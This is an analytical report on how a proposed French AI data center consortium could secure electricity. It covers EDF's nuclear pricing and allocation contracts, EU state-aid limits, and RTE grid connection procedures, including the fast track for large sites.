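In the long term, the French government plans to build more reactors. EDF is preparing six large reactors of a new design, the EPR2, in pairs at Penly and Gravelines on the northern coast and at Bugey. According to Boursorama's *Le Livret A va financer en partie le nouveau nucléaire en France* (2026), they would cost €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, and the state would lend 60% of the money at a favorable rate. EDF is due to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026 and plans to start the first reactor by 2038.

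That date is later than the one President Emmanuel Macron gave when he announced the programme in February 2022. He aimed for about 2035, although a government audit that month already mentioned 2037, according to Le Trois' *les EPR2 ne seront mis en service qu'en 2038*. RTE does not count on any electricity from new reactors before 2035. Even if EDF keeps to its current schedule, AION could have been operating for nearly ten years by the time the first EPR2 starts.

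On 1 December 2026 Macron told Politico that he would announce eight more large reactors "in a few days". He linked them to AI, calling energy one of the bottlenecks in the AI race and saying that France was in a very good position, according to Boursorama (2026). He did not say where EDF would build them, when or at what cost. In 2022 he had already ordered studies for eight reactors beyond the first six.

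The president chairs the nuclear policy council, which sets the main lines of French nuclear policy. The council is due to consider the eight reactors on 8 December, so as of 5 December it has made no decision on them. If it approves them, EDF will still need sites, financing and permits.

According to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : Macron s’apprête à officialiser la construction de 8 EPR2 supplémentaires*, the additional reactors should start operating between 2040 and some time after 2050, too late for the current wave of data center construction. The article cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers worldwide will use 1,300 TWh in 2035, up from 500 TWh in 2024. Macron's argument works better for the reactors France already has, which, together with dams, wind and solar farms, would supply AION in its first decade.

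The new reactors may not add much to the surplus. RTE says France should plan for its existing reactors to close from the 2040s, so at least some of the new ones would replace old ones.

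## What the electricity would cost and how EDF could sell it

A data center drawing a constant 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh of electricity a year. At €60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), that would cost about €526 million, and each €10 change in the price would change the bill by €88 million. EDF's cost of producing nuclear electricity and the average French market price in 2025 are both close to €60 per MWh. But in the first days of December 2026, buyers on the French market paid more than six times as much.

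### Four meanings of "cheap"

AION's members call French electricity affordable without saying which price they mean. The production cost is what EDF spends per megawatt-hour to run its reactors. The wholesale price is what producers, suppliers and traders pay one another. The contract price is what a single customer agrees with EDF, usually for several years. The full bill also includes grid charges and taxes.

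The Commission de régulation de l'énergie (CRE), France's energy regulator, estimates the production cost at least every three years. Its *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie publie son évaluation des coûts complets* (2025) puts the cost at €60.3 per MWh for 2026–2028 and €63.4 for 2029–2031, in 2026 euros. Fuel, staff and other operating expenses account for more than half of it, and depreciation and a return on capital for nearly all the rest. Most of these costs are fixed, so the cost per MWh could rise to almost €68 if output fell to 320 TWh a year from the 362 TWh that CRE assumes. But an extra megawatt-hour from a reactor that EDF would otherwise have turned down costs little more than the fuel.

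Wholesale electricity prices can be high even when production costs are low. In the daily auction for next-day delivery, part of the spot market, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Prix de l’électricité*. If that station burns gas, EDF receives the same price for its nuclear electricity. RTE's *Spot electricity prices remained relatively stable in 2025, while futures prices fell* puts the average French spot price at €276 in 2022, €58 in 2024 and €61 in 2025.

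Wind and solar power, as well as nuclear, helped keep prices low in 2025. CRE estimates that the wind and solar farms built since 2020 lowered that year's average price by about €20, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Les EnR font baisser la facture des Français* (2026). Taxpayers bear part of the cost, because the state compensates many of these producers when market prices are low. La Tribune's *Énergies renouvelables électriques* (2026) puts this support at €6.18 billion in 2025 and cites a CRE forecast of €8.38 billion for 2027. CRE made the forecast in July, when it still expected low prices to last.

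Prices rose sharply in the autumn. Conflict in the Middle East had made gas more expensive, French reservoirs were half empty, and calm, cloudy weather in November cut wind and solar output across northwestern Europe. The French spot price reached €334 on one Monday that month, the highest since December 2022, according to Bloomberg's *European Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Generation Slumps* (2026). It averaged €368 on 3 December and €397 on 4 December, according to Libnanews' *Électricité*. German wind farms produced only 3.6 GW on 3 December, down from 22.3 GW the day before. Low wind output in Germany also raises French prices because the two countries trade electricity.

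A data center operator would rarely buy everything at the spot price. It can fix a price in advance on the forward market. Journal de l'Économie's *Factures d'électricité* (2026) gave these prices in November for delivery in 2027:

| Country | Forward price for 2027, €/MWh | Cost of 1 GW for a year, € million | Difference from France, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 113 | 990 | – |
| Spain | 120 | 1,051 | 61 |
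| Germany | 145 | 1,270 | 280 |
| Italy | 171 | 1,498 | 508 |

Electricity is clearly cheaper in France than in Germany and Italy, but only slightly cheaper than in Spain. French electricity has also become much more expensive. In December 2025 the forward price for 2026 was €49.75, according to Argus Media's *Viewpoint* (2025).

AION is unlikely to be operating before about the end of 2028, so the prices for 2028 and 2029 matter more to it than the price for 2027. They are less widely reported, but traders seem to regard the surge as temporary. On the European exchange EEX, the price for the nearest year rose more than those for later years in October, as pv magazine Deutschland reported then. It also fell more in November, as gas became cheaper, according to the magazine's *Enervis PPA-Price-Tracker für Photovoltaik* (2026). In May, gas for 2029 already cost over a third less than gas for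 2027, according to TotalEnergies' *Flash info hebdo* (2026). French electricity for 2029 is therefore probably cheaper than €113, but it may not be as cheap as €60.

None of these prices includes grid charges or taxes. CRE put the cost of producing and delivering electricity to the average French consumer at €125.4 per MWh in 2025, about twice that year's spot price, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports. A gigawatt data center would pay much less than average for delivery because it would connect directly to the high-voltage grid, without using the local lines that serve homes. France also taxes electricity at a reduced rate for large data centers that meet certain conditions. Every €10 per MWh of grid charges and taxes would add €88 million a year.

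### Selling nuclear power after ARENH

Until 31 December 2025, a scheme called ARENH let competing suppliers buy part of EDF's nuclear output for their customers. The regulated price was €42 per MWh, according to CRE's *Rapport de surveillance 2025* (2026), about €18 less than CRE's current estimate of the production cost. At that price, a constant supply of one gigawatt would cost €368 million a year, but the scheme ended before AION could use it.

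EDF now sells its nuclear output at prices it agrees with buyers. It sells much of this output on the wholesale market, often a year or more ahead, or to its own retail customers. It also offers businesses medium-term contracts, which fix a price up to about five years ahead based on forward prices. Since 2023, EDF has offered nuclear allocation contracts (CAPN) to customers willing to commit for longer, with a price based on what the reactors cost to run.

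A medium-term contract would be the simplest option for AION's first phase, but its price would depend heavily on when it was signed. A company that fixed its price in November 2026 for the following year paid more than twice as much as one that did so in December 2025.

The state also imposes a levy when EDF's nuclear revenue averages more than €78 per MWh over the year, taking half of the amount between €78 and €110 and 90% of anything above €110. The money helps lower the bills of everyone with a supply contract, according to CRE's *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie du 8 janvier 2026* (2026). Autorité de la concurrence (2026), France's competition authority, traces the scheme to an agreement between the state and EDF in November 2023. A parliamentary report by the Assemblée nationale notes that France had fought for the right to use a different instrument for existing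 reactors, the contract for difference, but then did not use it. Such a contract sets a reference price and compensates the seller or the buyer when the market price differs from it.

CRE expected no levy for 2026 because it estimated EDF's nuclear revenue at only €66.08 per MWh (CRE, *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie du 26 février 2026*, 2026). Its estimate for 2027, made in January before the surge, was even lower, at €60.94 (CRE, *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie communique sa première estimation des revenus*, 2026). EDF's revenue should now be higher, but it will rise more slowly than market prices because EDF sells much of its output in advance.

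If EDF sold a full year's output of 360 TWh at €113 per MWh, the levy would take €16 per MWh from the part of the price between €78 and €110 and €2.70 from the part above. The total of €18.70 per MWh would raise €6.7 billion, enough to lower bills by about €15 per MWh across French consumption of 450 TWh. AION should benefit like any other consumer, so the levy would partly protect a French site from very high prices, an advantage that forward prices do not reflect. But the government can revise the thresholds, and rival data centers in France would receive the same reduction.

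### How an allocation contract works

EDF's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) pour la commercialisation de contrats d'allocation* (2025), published in July, sets out the terms of a planned auction of 1,800 MW of allocation contracts lasting 10 or 15 years. Suppliers, electricity producers and consumers using more than 7 GWh a year can bid, so a data center of about 1 MW would be large enough.

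The customer first pays a lump sum for each kilowatt it reserves. Bidders compete only on this sum, which the winners pay in full on signing, before they receive any electricity. The document gives no starting price. At €100 per kilowatt, for example, a customer reserving one gigawatt would pay €100 million.

The payment buys a share of the output of EDF's existing reactors, except Flamanville 3, which is too new to have a track record. These reactors have a combined capacity of 61,370 MW, so a customer reserving 100 MW receives 0.16% of their output. Each month, EDF forecasts the fleet's output for every week of the following month and delivers the customer's share of that forecast. At the end of the year, the two sides settle any difference from actual output at spot prices.

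The customer also pays a monthly share of the fleet's actual costs, made up of a fixed amount per megawatt for operation, maintenance and investment, and an amount per megawatt-hour for fuel. EDF adds a fixed annual management fee. EDF alone decides when to repair reactors or reduce their output. The customer can audit the costs and resell the electricity, but must promise to do nothing that could harm the image of nuclear power.

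If reactors stop, the customer receives less electricity but still pays its share of the fixed costs. It also has to buy replacement power on the market, probably when prices are high. EDF limits this risk with a floor of about 310 TWh of fleet output a year, below which the customer's financial exposure stops growing. In return, EDF keeps the benefit of any output above about 410 TWh. The floor does not cover losses from events for which EDF is not responsible.

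The floor still leaves the customer with a large risk. CRE forecasts that the fleet without Flamanville 3 will produce about 354 TWh a year, which would give a customer with 1 GW reserved about 5.8 TWh. At the floor, the customer would get 5.1 TWh. Replacing the missing 0.7 TWh at the average spot price of 2022 would cost almost €200 million. French nuclear output that year was below the floor, so the floor would have applied if EDF had been responsible for the losses.

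To supply a 1 GW data center with 8.76 TWh in a normal year, AION would therefore need to reserve about 1.5 GW, or 84% of everything EDF planned to auction. EDF may also limit how much each bidder can buy. An allocation contract could more easily cover the 100 MW first phase, which would require reserving about 150 MW.

### The Data4 contract

Data4, which runs data centers in several European countries, was the first data center operator in France to sign an allocation contract. According to EDF, the contract gives Data4 a 40 MW share of EDF's nuclear fleet for 12 years, or about 230 GWh a year, with deliveries due to start in 2026.

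The figures are consistent with Data4 receiving a share of the nuclear fleet's output. A constant 40 MW would come to 350 GWh a year. Data4's 230 GWh is 66% of that, or about 26 MW on average. If the whole fleet ran at 66% of its capacity, it would produce about 353 TWh a year, which is within the range EDF forecasts for 2026.

Deliveries under Data4's contract with EDF fall when EDF's reactors produce less, so the contract alone cannot guarantee continuous access to low-carbon energy. Data4 relies on the grid and other suppliers for the rest. François Stérin, Data4's chief operating officer, said that the contract and renewable power purchase agreements together guarantee "reliable, resilient, and continuous access" to low-carbon energy. Nuclear Engineering International's *Data4 secures nuclear power deal with EDF* describes the price as tied to reactor performance rather than market rates,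 which is true only of the electricity the contract covers. Data4 pays other prices for what it buys elsewhere.

Neither company has disclosed the price, so it is unclear whether Data4 pays more or less than €60. The contract's 12-year term differs from the 10- and 15-year terms in EDF's auction plan, which suggests that Data4 negotiated directly with EDF. The oil company TotalEnergies also signed for 12 years, starting in January 2028, but says its contract will cover only about 60% of the electricity needs of its French refining and chemicals sites.

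These deals show that AION would not have needed EDF as a member to get an allocation contract. They are also much smaller than AION would want. At full load, its first phase would need almost four times Data4's share, and the full gigawatt would need almost forty times.

### Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing

The AMD MI355X chips that Scaleway is buying for Sweden each draw about 1,400 W, according to Le Café du Geek's *Scaleway étend son infrastructure d’IA en Europe avec un supercalculateur AMD* (2026). Running one for a year uses about 12.3 MWh, which costs €740 at €60 per MWh and €1,390 at €113. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of euros and become outdated within a few years.

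The same is true of a whole data center. A fully equipped gigawatt would cost roughly €33 billion, with about €10 billion for the site and building and €23 billion for computing equipment. Spreading the equipment cost over five years and the rest over twenty gives about €5.1 billion a year, before interest and staff.

| Electricity price | Electricity for 1 GW, € million a year | Share of electricity and equipment costs combined |
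|---|---|---|
| €60 (close to EDF's production cost) | 526 | 9% |
| €113 (French forward price for 2027) | 990 | 16% |
| €145 (German forward price for 2027) | 1,270 | 20% |

At 2027 forward prices, running the data center in Germany instead of France would raise its yearly cost by about 5%, or €280 million. That gives AION a useful advantage in a tender that rewards cheap computing time, but a fast grid connection may be worth more than cheap electricity. If the equipment sat idle for a month while waiting for a connection, it would lose about €380 million in value, more than a year's savings from French prices.

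Electricity matters more to a company that rents out space to tenants who bring their own chips. On the same assumptions, the building would cost about €500 million a year, and electricity at €60 per MWh would make up half of the total cost. Much of AION's gigawatt might be rented out this way, because AION's budget would not cover the chips. The tenants would normally pay for the electricity, but they would compare its price with what data centers in other countries charge.

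### Why EDF cannot simply give AION a discount

Because EDF is state-owned, EU state-aid rules apply when it favors particular companies on the state's behalf. The usual test is whether a private company in EDF's position would have accepted the same terms. If not, the European Commission could treat a discount for AION as aid and order AION to pay it back. France could ask the Commission for approval beforehand, but that would take time and might fail.

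EDF also produces most of France's electricity, and EU competition law bars dominant companies from putting some customers at a disadvantage by charging them more for the same thing. If AION received a special price, Data4 could complain, as could any large cloud company or a rival French bidder such as ÆTHER. In 2010 the Commission made EDF commit to shortening its contracts with large industrial customers and dropping restrictions on resale, to leave more room for competing suppliers. That commitment may be one reason EDF lets holders of allocation contracts resell their electricity freely.

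Even a modest discount of €10 per megawatt-hour on a full gigawatt would total about €1.05 billion over 12 years, slightly more than the EU and France together might spend on computing time from the project.

EDF can still charge AION less if AION costs less to serve. A customer may deserve a lower price if it buys steadily, pays upfront, commits for 15 years or can reduce its consumption on cold evenings. But EDF would have to offer similar terms to comparable customers. An open auction makes it easier to show that EDF has done so, because any qualified bidder can compete.

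EDF also has a commercial reason to refuse. If it sold AION 8.76 TWh a year at €60 per MWh when the market price was €113, it would give up €464 million a year before the levy. In early 2026, CRE expected EDF to earn about €61 per MWh in 2027, so supplying a steady customer at €60 would have cost it almost nothing.

### Why Scaleway and Mistral went to Scandinavia

On 13 October 2026, Scaleway, AION's founder, announced an AI supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France. It also plans a cluster of several thousand Nvidia B300 chips in Copenhagen, according to TelecomTV's *Iliad's Scaleway bangs the digital sovereignty drum*. Bull, another AION member, will assemble the Swedish machine. Mistral, which was in talks to join AION in May, has chosen Sweden for a €1.2 billion investment.

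Mistral's choice is especially striking because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is a prominent advocate of the French energy argument. *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told leaders at a G7 lunch in June that France's relatively cheap power was a strategic asset the country risked squandering.

Sweden has often had cheaper electricity than France. In 2024, the spot price averaged about €36 per MWh in the Stockholm area, compared with €58 in France. For a site using one gigawatt continuously, that difference would be worth about €190 million a year. But Copenhagen averaged about €70, and Nordic prices rise in dry years, when dams have less water. In November 2026, the Danish trader Mind Energy warned that low reservoirs and expensive gas were pushing up Nordic prices as well, according to UA.News' *Ціна електроенергії у Франції зросла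 до максимуму з 2022 року*.

Price may not have been the deciding factor, though. Scaleway said it chose Sweden for its largely low-carbon electricity and strong AI industry, according to TradingPedia, and it already sells services there through the telecoms operator Tele2. For Copenhagen, Scaleway's Damien Lucas stressed being close to customers. The company is also opening cloud sites in Milan and Frankfurt, although electricity is more expensive in Italy and Germany than in France. Scaleway expects its AI clusters in Paris, Copenhagen and Stockholm to reach only tens of megawatts in total. At that size, being near customers can easily outweigh a difference of €20 per MWh, which would be harder to ignore at a gigawatt.

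AION will probably bid in lot 1 of the EU tender, so the relevant comparison is with the other countries in that lot. French electricity has generally been cheaper than Czech, Danish or Polish electricity in recent years. Finland is the exception. Its spot price averaged about €46 per MWh in 2024, and like France it produces most of its electricity from low-carbon sources, including nuclear power.

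## Getting connected to the grid

France has a national electricity surplus, but a data center receives its power through particular lines and substations with limited capacity. If other customers have already reserved that capacity, a new customer has to wait for RTE, the grid operator, to build more, even when EDF is reducing its reactors' output.

Dunkirk, on the northern coast, is about 20 km from Gravelines, France's most powerful nuclear plant. In its long-term grid plan, RTE (2025) expected France as a whole to have enough low-carbon electricity, but still allowed four years for rebuilding the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid around Dunkirk. Near Fos-sur-Mer, west of Marseille, RTE could supply 600 MW of new demand without changing the grid, according to a diagram on the public consultation site debatpublic.fr (2025). It could eventually supply another 5,000 MW, but only with stronger lines,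 heavier use of the region's fossil-fuel power stations and customers who accept cuts to their supply.

### What a large connection needs

A customer can subscribe to less than its full connection capacity at first and ask for more later. RTE may have to do further work before it can deliver the increase, even if the new total is within the agreed capacity, according to CRE's *Délibération N°2025-193* (2025). A company that has secured a gigawatt of connection capacity may therefore have to wait years before it can draw that much.

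Enedis, which runs most of France's local grids, connects data centers of less than 40 MW, and RTE connects larger ones. A site drawing several hundred megawatts needs a 225 or 400 kV line nearby, because higher-voltage lines can carry more power. It also needs a link to that line, circuit breakers to isolate the link if something fails, and a substation with transformers that lower the voltage. Both the link and the data center need permits. If lines further away are already full at peak times, RTE also has to reinforce them.

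The link between a data center and the grid is usually short. Clubic's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* reports on a study by the Paris region's planning agency, which gives a typical length of 4 km, crossing four municipalities, and an average cost of €30 million, or 0.3% of AION's €10 billion budget. A connection of several hundred megawatts would cost more, but time is the bigger problem. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Les opérateurs de datacenters font face à des délais de raccordement* reports that the head of the data center company DataOne complained of a three-year wait for 1.2 km of cable.

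### Who decides

EDF has owned 50.1% of RTE since 2017, when it sold the rest to Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, and the insurer CNP Assurances. EU law allows an electricity producer to own a grid operator in this way only if the operator has its own management and staff and makes decisions about the grid independently.

According to CRE's *Délibération N°2026-46* (2026), CRE has certified that RTE complies with the French version of these rules. CRE must also approve RTE's contracts with EDF and the companies EDF controls, RTE's connection procedures and its yearly investment programme. When it reviews that programme, CRE checks that grid access is transparent and that RTE does not discriminate between customers.

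EDF cannot give AION grid capacity or move it up the queue. It can offer land near existing power lines and knowledge of how large grid connections work. The government has more influence than EDF because it chooses the sites that qualify for a faster procedure.

### The ordinary procedure

A company that wants an ordinary connection to RTE's grid goes through these steps:

1. It can ask for an exploratory study. RTE estimates the feasibility, cost and waiting time within six weeks, but the estimate does not bind it.
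2. It requests a technical and financial proposal, shows that it has access to the land and pays a flat fee. UFE, the French electricity industry association, gives the fee as €50,400 in a paper on storage projects. RTE has three months to send the proposal, which does bind it.
3. It accepts the proposal and pays a first instalment for detailed studies. This puts the project in the queue and reserves its capacity.
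4. It obtains its building and environmental permits while RTE completes the studies. It also has to document how much power it needs. If it has asked for much more and cannot explain why, RTE limits the connection to 125% of the documented need.
5. It signs a connection agreement, and RTE has the link built.

RTE can suspend requests for up to eight months in areas where it is studying a shared connection for several customers.

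Getting a grid connection takes years, although the paperwork takes only months. Olivier Micheli, who runs Data4, said in 2025 that the average wait had grown from two or three years to more than five, and that some waits were seven. In the most congested parts of the Paris region, the wait can reach nine years. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports waits of seven to ten years in Frankfurt and London, so France is no worse than its main rivals. RTE can speed up projects that the state considers strategic. It cut the wait for a Safran aircraft brake factory from the usual 60 months to 45.

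In *Délibération n°2026-104* (2026), the regulator CRE noted RTE's progress in sending proposals on time and meeting agreed connection dates, but said that RTE had to do more.

Since August 2025, customers have been able to ask for a connection that grows in four steps over ten years, which suits AION's plan to start small. The first step must be at least 10% and less than half of the final capacity, and the customer must reach at least 40% by the fifth year. A single 1 GW site could open with 100 MW, the size of AION's planned first phase, but would have to take at least 400 MW by the fifth year. If the customer did not use the power it had declared, RTE could reduce its capacity.

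### The fast-track procedure

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, RTE proposed a faster connection procedure for very large customers, and CRE approved it in May. It covers sites of 400 MW to 1 GW connecting directly to the 400 kV grid, which RTE aims to connect within three to four years. CRE's *Délibération N°2025-120* (2025) describes the procedure.

The state selects a site after RTE has confirmed that it can connect the site to the grid and the developer has confirmed that the land is available. The site must cover several tens of hectares and be close to a 400 kV line. RTE then reserves the capacity for nine months, or up to twelve if the developer is still choosing a company to build there. The developer does not have to hold a competition.

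Any company competing for the site provides a bank guarantee worth 10% of the cost of extending the grid to the site. The winner pays 30% of all connection costs when it signs its commitment with RTE, and has up to 16 months to obtain a building permit. It pays another 60% with the connection agreement and the rest when the connection is ready. If the winner fails to get the permit, RTE can release the capacity, unless the state asks to keep it for another project.

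In return, the company gets firm power before RTE has finished reinforcing the grid further away. Until then, RTE may have to spend more on managing the grid, for example by paying power stations near the site to produce more. The company covers this extra cost through an additional charge.

The government has designated many more sites for data centers than RTE can connect this way. Its first list had 35 sites totaling 1,200 hectares, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France*. Sixteen of them, each covering 18 to 50 hectares, were available in 2025. The five largest were not, and three of those will be available only after 2028. The list has since grown to 63 sites, Clubic reports.

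Only a few of these have reached the fast track. The news site Vos Actualités reported in *4,1 milliards d'euros* (2026) that by October 2026 RTE had identified four projects, at Fouju and Montereau southeast of Paris, Escaudain near Valenciennes and Le Bosquel near Amiens. RTE was studying two more, near Amiens and at the port of Dunkirk. Montereau is the most relevant to AION because Opcore plans to build a data center there.

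The first fast-track contract went to Campus IA, the Fouju project, around the end of 2025. RTE is due to provide 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, and the site could eventually reach 1,400 MW, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Un raccordement électrique express pour le mégaprojet de Campus IA français*. Mistral, a possible AION member, is a partner in Campus IA, so it already has a way to get French grid capacity without the consortium.

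Connecting the first 240 MW in two years would be much faster than the three to four years that RTE normally allows. The explanation is probably a temporary tap, a branch from an existing line with a circuit breaker at only one end. Taps are quick to build, but they increase the risk of power cuts and make maintenance harder. French rules have therefore generally excluded them for sites above 120 MW, and always on the 400 kV grid. The government drafted an exception for temporary taps of up to 240 MW, lasting three years or in some cases five, and the regulator, CRE, supported it in *Délibération N°2026-55* (2026). The exception may not have been in force by May 2026, when a report by a working group on digital technology and electrification still proposed 400 kV taps (Groupe de travail numérique, 2026).

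Fast-track work also appears to be running late. In February 2026, RTE's budget for the year included €20.9 million for these projects, according to CRE's *Délibération N°2026-54* (2026). The figure in October was €11 million. If both figures cover the same work, RTE will spend about half what it had planned.

### What customers have reserved and what they use

RTE's latest total is 37 GW of projects with secured access to the grid, including 21 GW of data centers, according to board member Thomas Veyrenc in Révolution Énergétique's *Les data centers représenteront 10 % de la consommation électrique française*. The earlier data center figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the think tank The Shift Project, as reported in Breizh-info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026).

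| | All projects, GW | Data centers, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 21 | 5 |
| Late 2025 | about 30 | 14 |
| Mid-2026 | 33 | about 24 |
| Autumn 2026 | 37 | 21 |

The apparent drop in data center capacity during 2026 may mean that some developers gave up, or that the two figures count different contracts.

French data centers consumed 4.3 TWh in 2024, an average of about 0.5 GW, according to *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026) by SDES, the environment ministry's statistics office. Data center developers have now reserved 43 times as much grid capacity, mostly for sites that do not exist yet. Even the industry expects data centers to draw much less than that. A study for its lobby group, France Datacenter, forecasts that they will use 50 TWh in 2035, an average of 5.7 GW.

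Existing data centers in the Paris region draw 20–40% of the power they have reserved, Clubic reports. Operators reserve enough for a full building, which takes years to fill, and keep a margin for hot days and equipment failures. RTE has to keep the reserved power available, so it may tell the next applicant that the grid is full even when much of its capacity is unused.

The Paris region has the longest queue. At the end of 2025, RTE supplied six data centers there directly, was connecting about fifty more and was studying about thirty others, according to RTE (2026).

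### Reforming the queue

RTE has traditionally handled connection requests in order of arrival. This encourages companies to apply before they have permits or financing, and some use reservations to block competitors, according to the planning agency's study. CRE and RTE have been changing the rules in stages.

Since August 2025, RTE has been able to reduce a customer's connection capacity if it goes unused. Since 29 June 2026, every project in the queue has had to show progress, including those that joined under the old rules. A February 2025 decree, described in Les EPL's *Raccordement au réseau d’électricité* (2025), also lets the prefect, the state's local representative, change the order of certain industrial projects where capacity is short. At Fos, RTE can start this process if demand exceeds capacity and at least one project would wait more than five years. The law was written with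 factories and energy projects in mind, so a data center in an industrial port could lose its place to a steelworks.

The next reform would replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", so projects with land, permits and financing would move ahead of those without. RTE consulted companies on the reform from January to March 2026, and it should take effect in early 2027, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*. RTE asked, among other things, how long a company should have to obtain a building permit and whether to restrict the sale of connection contracts to prevent speculation. France Industrie responded for manufacturers in *Consultation publique RTE sur la Refonte du Raccordement des clients* (2026).

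The industry disagrees about how far RTE should go in choosing between projects. UFE opposes different connection terms for different types of customer, with narrow exceptions such as the fast track and essential public services. But local authorities in the Paris region fear that data centers, which can raise money faster than factories, will take the power that new industry needs. A rule that favors projects with financing could make this more likely.

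The reform could help or hurt AION. A gigafactory that depends on winning an EU tender would not look ready, because its financing is not secured until EuroHPC chooses it. A data center that Opcore, Orange or Verne would build even without the tender could qualify much sooner, which gives AION a strong reason to use its members' and partners' existing projects.

### Accepting cuts in return for a faster connection

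RTE plans its grid for the worst hours, such as a cold evening when an important line is out of service. For most of the year, the lines have spare capacity. Under a flexible connection, a customer agrees to reduce its consumption during the worst hours, and RTE can connect it without waiting for all the reinforcements. RTE has offered such connections since 2024, according to CRE (2026), and they are usually cheaper and faster than standard ones. RTE is also running a pilot in the Paris region that frees 1 GW of capacity for customers willing to accept limits.

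Flexible offers may also become available on local grids. In May 2026, CRE consulted on letting every customer of these grids request one, an idea that UFE (2026) supports.

A data center can cope with short cuts in its power supply by using batteries or generators, or by pausing non-urgent work. For example, it can pause training an AI model and resume later from a saved copy, but chatbot users expect an immediate answer.

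The cost of these power cuts would probably be acceptable. If RTE cut the whole 100 MW for 100 hours a year and AION had no backup, the idle equipment would cost about €5 million a year. A month's delay would leave the same equipment idle at a cost of about €38 million, a tenth of the figure for a gigawatt and more than seven years' worth of such cuts. This assumes that RTE keeps cuts to around 100 hours a year, a limit AION would want written into the contract.

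The EU tender limits how far AION could rely on a flexible connection, because capacity that RTE can cut at peak times may not count towards the firm capacity that EuroHPC requires. Flexible capacity would be easier to use for the rest of the gigawatt, which AION would sell to commercial customers on negotiable terms.

### Could AION be ready by late 2028?

Under EuroHPC's 18-month rule, AION would need power by about the end of 2028. A company that applied to RTE for an ordinary connection in December 2026 would receive its proposal in March 2027. Even if the connection took only three years after that, the company would not have power until spring 2030. Without a temporary tap, the fast track would take about as long. AION therefore needs a site that already has power or is well advanced in the queue.

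| Type of site | Power by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|
| Existing data center with unused capacity | Yes, if the operator has not promised it to other customers |
| Site with a signed connection agreement | Yes, if RTE's delivery date is early enough |
| Fast-track site with a temporary tap | Possible, if the company signs by about the end of 2026 and RTE is as fast as at Fouju |
| New site needing an ordinary RTE connection | Very unlikely |
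| New fast-track site without a tap | Very unlikely |

The six data centers that RTE supplies in the Paris region have a combined capacity of 640 MW, according to Clubic. If they use 20–40% of it, as other data centers in the region do, 380–510 MW is idle. Operators have probably sold much of this idle capacity to customers who are still moving in, and older buildings may lack the cooling that AI chips need. Still, a first phase of 100 MW would take only a fifth to a quarter of the idle capacity.

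Starting with 100 MW also makes the connection easier in other ways. Even if the figure covers only the computing equipment, AION would need a connection of 111–118 MW. That is just below 120 MW, the level above which French rules generally exclude permanent taps, so RTE might be able to tap an existing 225 kV line, which is a simpler way to connect the site. The smaller phase 1 that EuroHPC expects would need at most about 35 MW from the grid, little enough for Enedis to connect the site without RTE.

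In phase 2, AION's main site would need a connection of 133–141 MW. EuroHPC allows a move to a bigger site for that phase, so AION could use the campus that Verne and Ardian plan near Paris. The first stage of the campus is due by 2030, which looks too late for phase 1 but could be ready for phase 2.

Spreading the gigawatt over several sites would reduce the risk that one late connection stops the whole project. But ten sites of 100 MW would need ten connections and ten sets of permits, and none would be large enough for the fast track. Companies asked CRE to open the fast track to smaller sites on the 225 kV grid, but CRE refused because almost every project would then qualify. Two or three sites of 400 MW or more would work better. At Fouju, RTE expects to deliver 700 MW about four years after signing, so if AION signed similar contracts in 2027, it would have most of its gigawatt in about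 2031.

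## EDF's former power station sites

EDF owns land where a data center could get power sooner than on an ordinary plot. Since 2025 it has offered developers six sites, most of them former coal- or gas-fired power stations with high-voltage lines nearby. One of them, Montereau, southeast of Paris, may become part of AION's gigafactory, but neither EDF nor the consortium has said it will.

### What an old power station offers

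A coal-fired power station needed a large plot, a high-voltage line to carry its output away and usually a river for cooling. A data center can use all three. A line that once carried 250 MW out of a site can carry about as much in. Clubic's *Orange et Morrison lancent un data center souverain en France* (2026) reports RTE's estimate that connecting a site 10 km from the 400 kV grid takes 2,000 tonnes of cable. RTE often has to build or enlarge a substation as well. A developer who builds next to an existing line avoids much of this work.

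Most of the equipment on the site still has to be new. A power station's transformers raise the voltage from the generators to grid level, while a data center needs transformers that lower it, along with switchgear, batteries and backup generators. A power station can manage with a single line because a fault on it only loses the owner some sales, but a data center's customers expect a second line to take over.

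Reversing the flow can also overload lines further away. A power station reduces the load on the lines that bring electricity into its area, while a data center adds to it. If a 400 MW data center replaced a running 250 MW power station, the area would need 650 MW more from elsewhere. Several of EDF's stations closed ten or twenty years ago, so RTE may have promised some of the capacity they freed to other customers. RTE has to study each site to determine how much power is available.

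The river is the least important of the three. A coal plant needed a river to cool its steam, but a data center can cool its chips with water that circulates in a closed loop and releases its heat to the air. A data center operator that wanted to use river water would need its own permit.

### How a developer gets a site

EDF remains the owner of the land. It chooses a company through a call for expressions of interest and then grants a construction lease, under which the tenant pays rent and puts up its own building. French law allows these leases to run for 18 to 99 years, and the building normally passes to the landowner when the lease ends. EDF has not published the length or rent of any of its data center leases.

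EDF's *Procédure de demande d'accès aux documents de L'Appel à Manifestation d'Intérêt* describes the application process for one site, Loire-sur-Rhône near Lyon. The call opened on 22 December 2025, and companies had four weeks to apply. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see the selection criteria and the full site description. Initial proposals were due at the end of February and final ones in April.

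Candidates had to describe at least two data centers they had built and run, including how fully each was used. A company without that record could show in another way that it could build more than 50 MW of capacity and keep it well used. Usage matters to EDF because an underused data center buys little electricity, and those in the Paris region use on average only 20–40% of the power they have reserved.

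Groups of companies could apply together if each member supplied its own documents, so AION could have competed for the site in its own name.

A company that wins a call first receives only a promise of a lease, and its project can still fail at any point before the final lease. The company then carries out technical and environmental studies. At Bouchain, near Valenciennes, EDF says the final lease will follow only once the developer has its permits.

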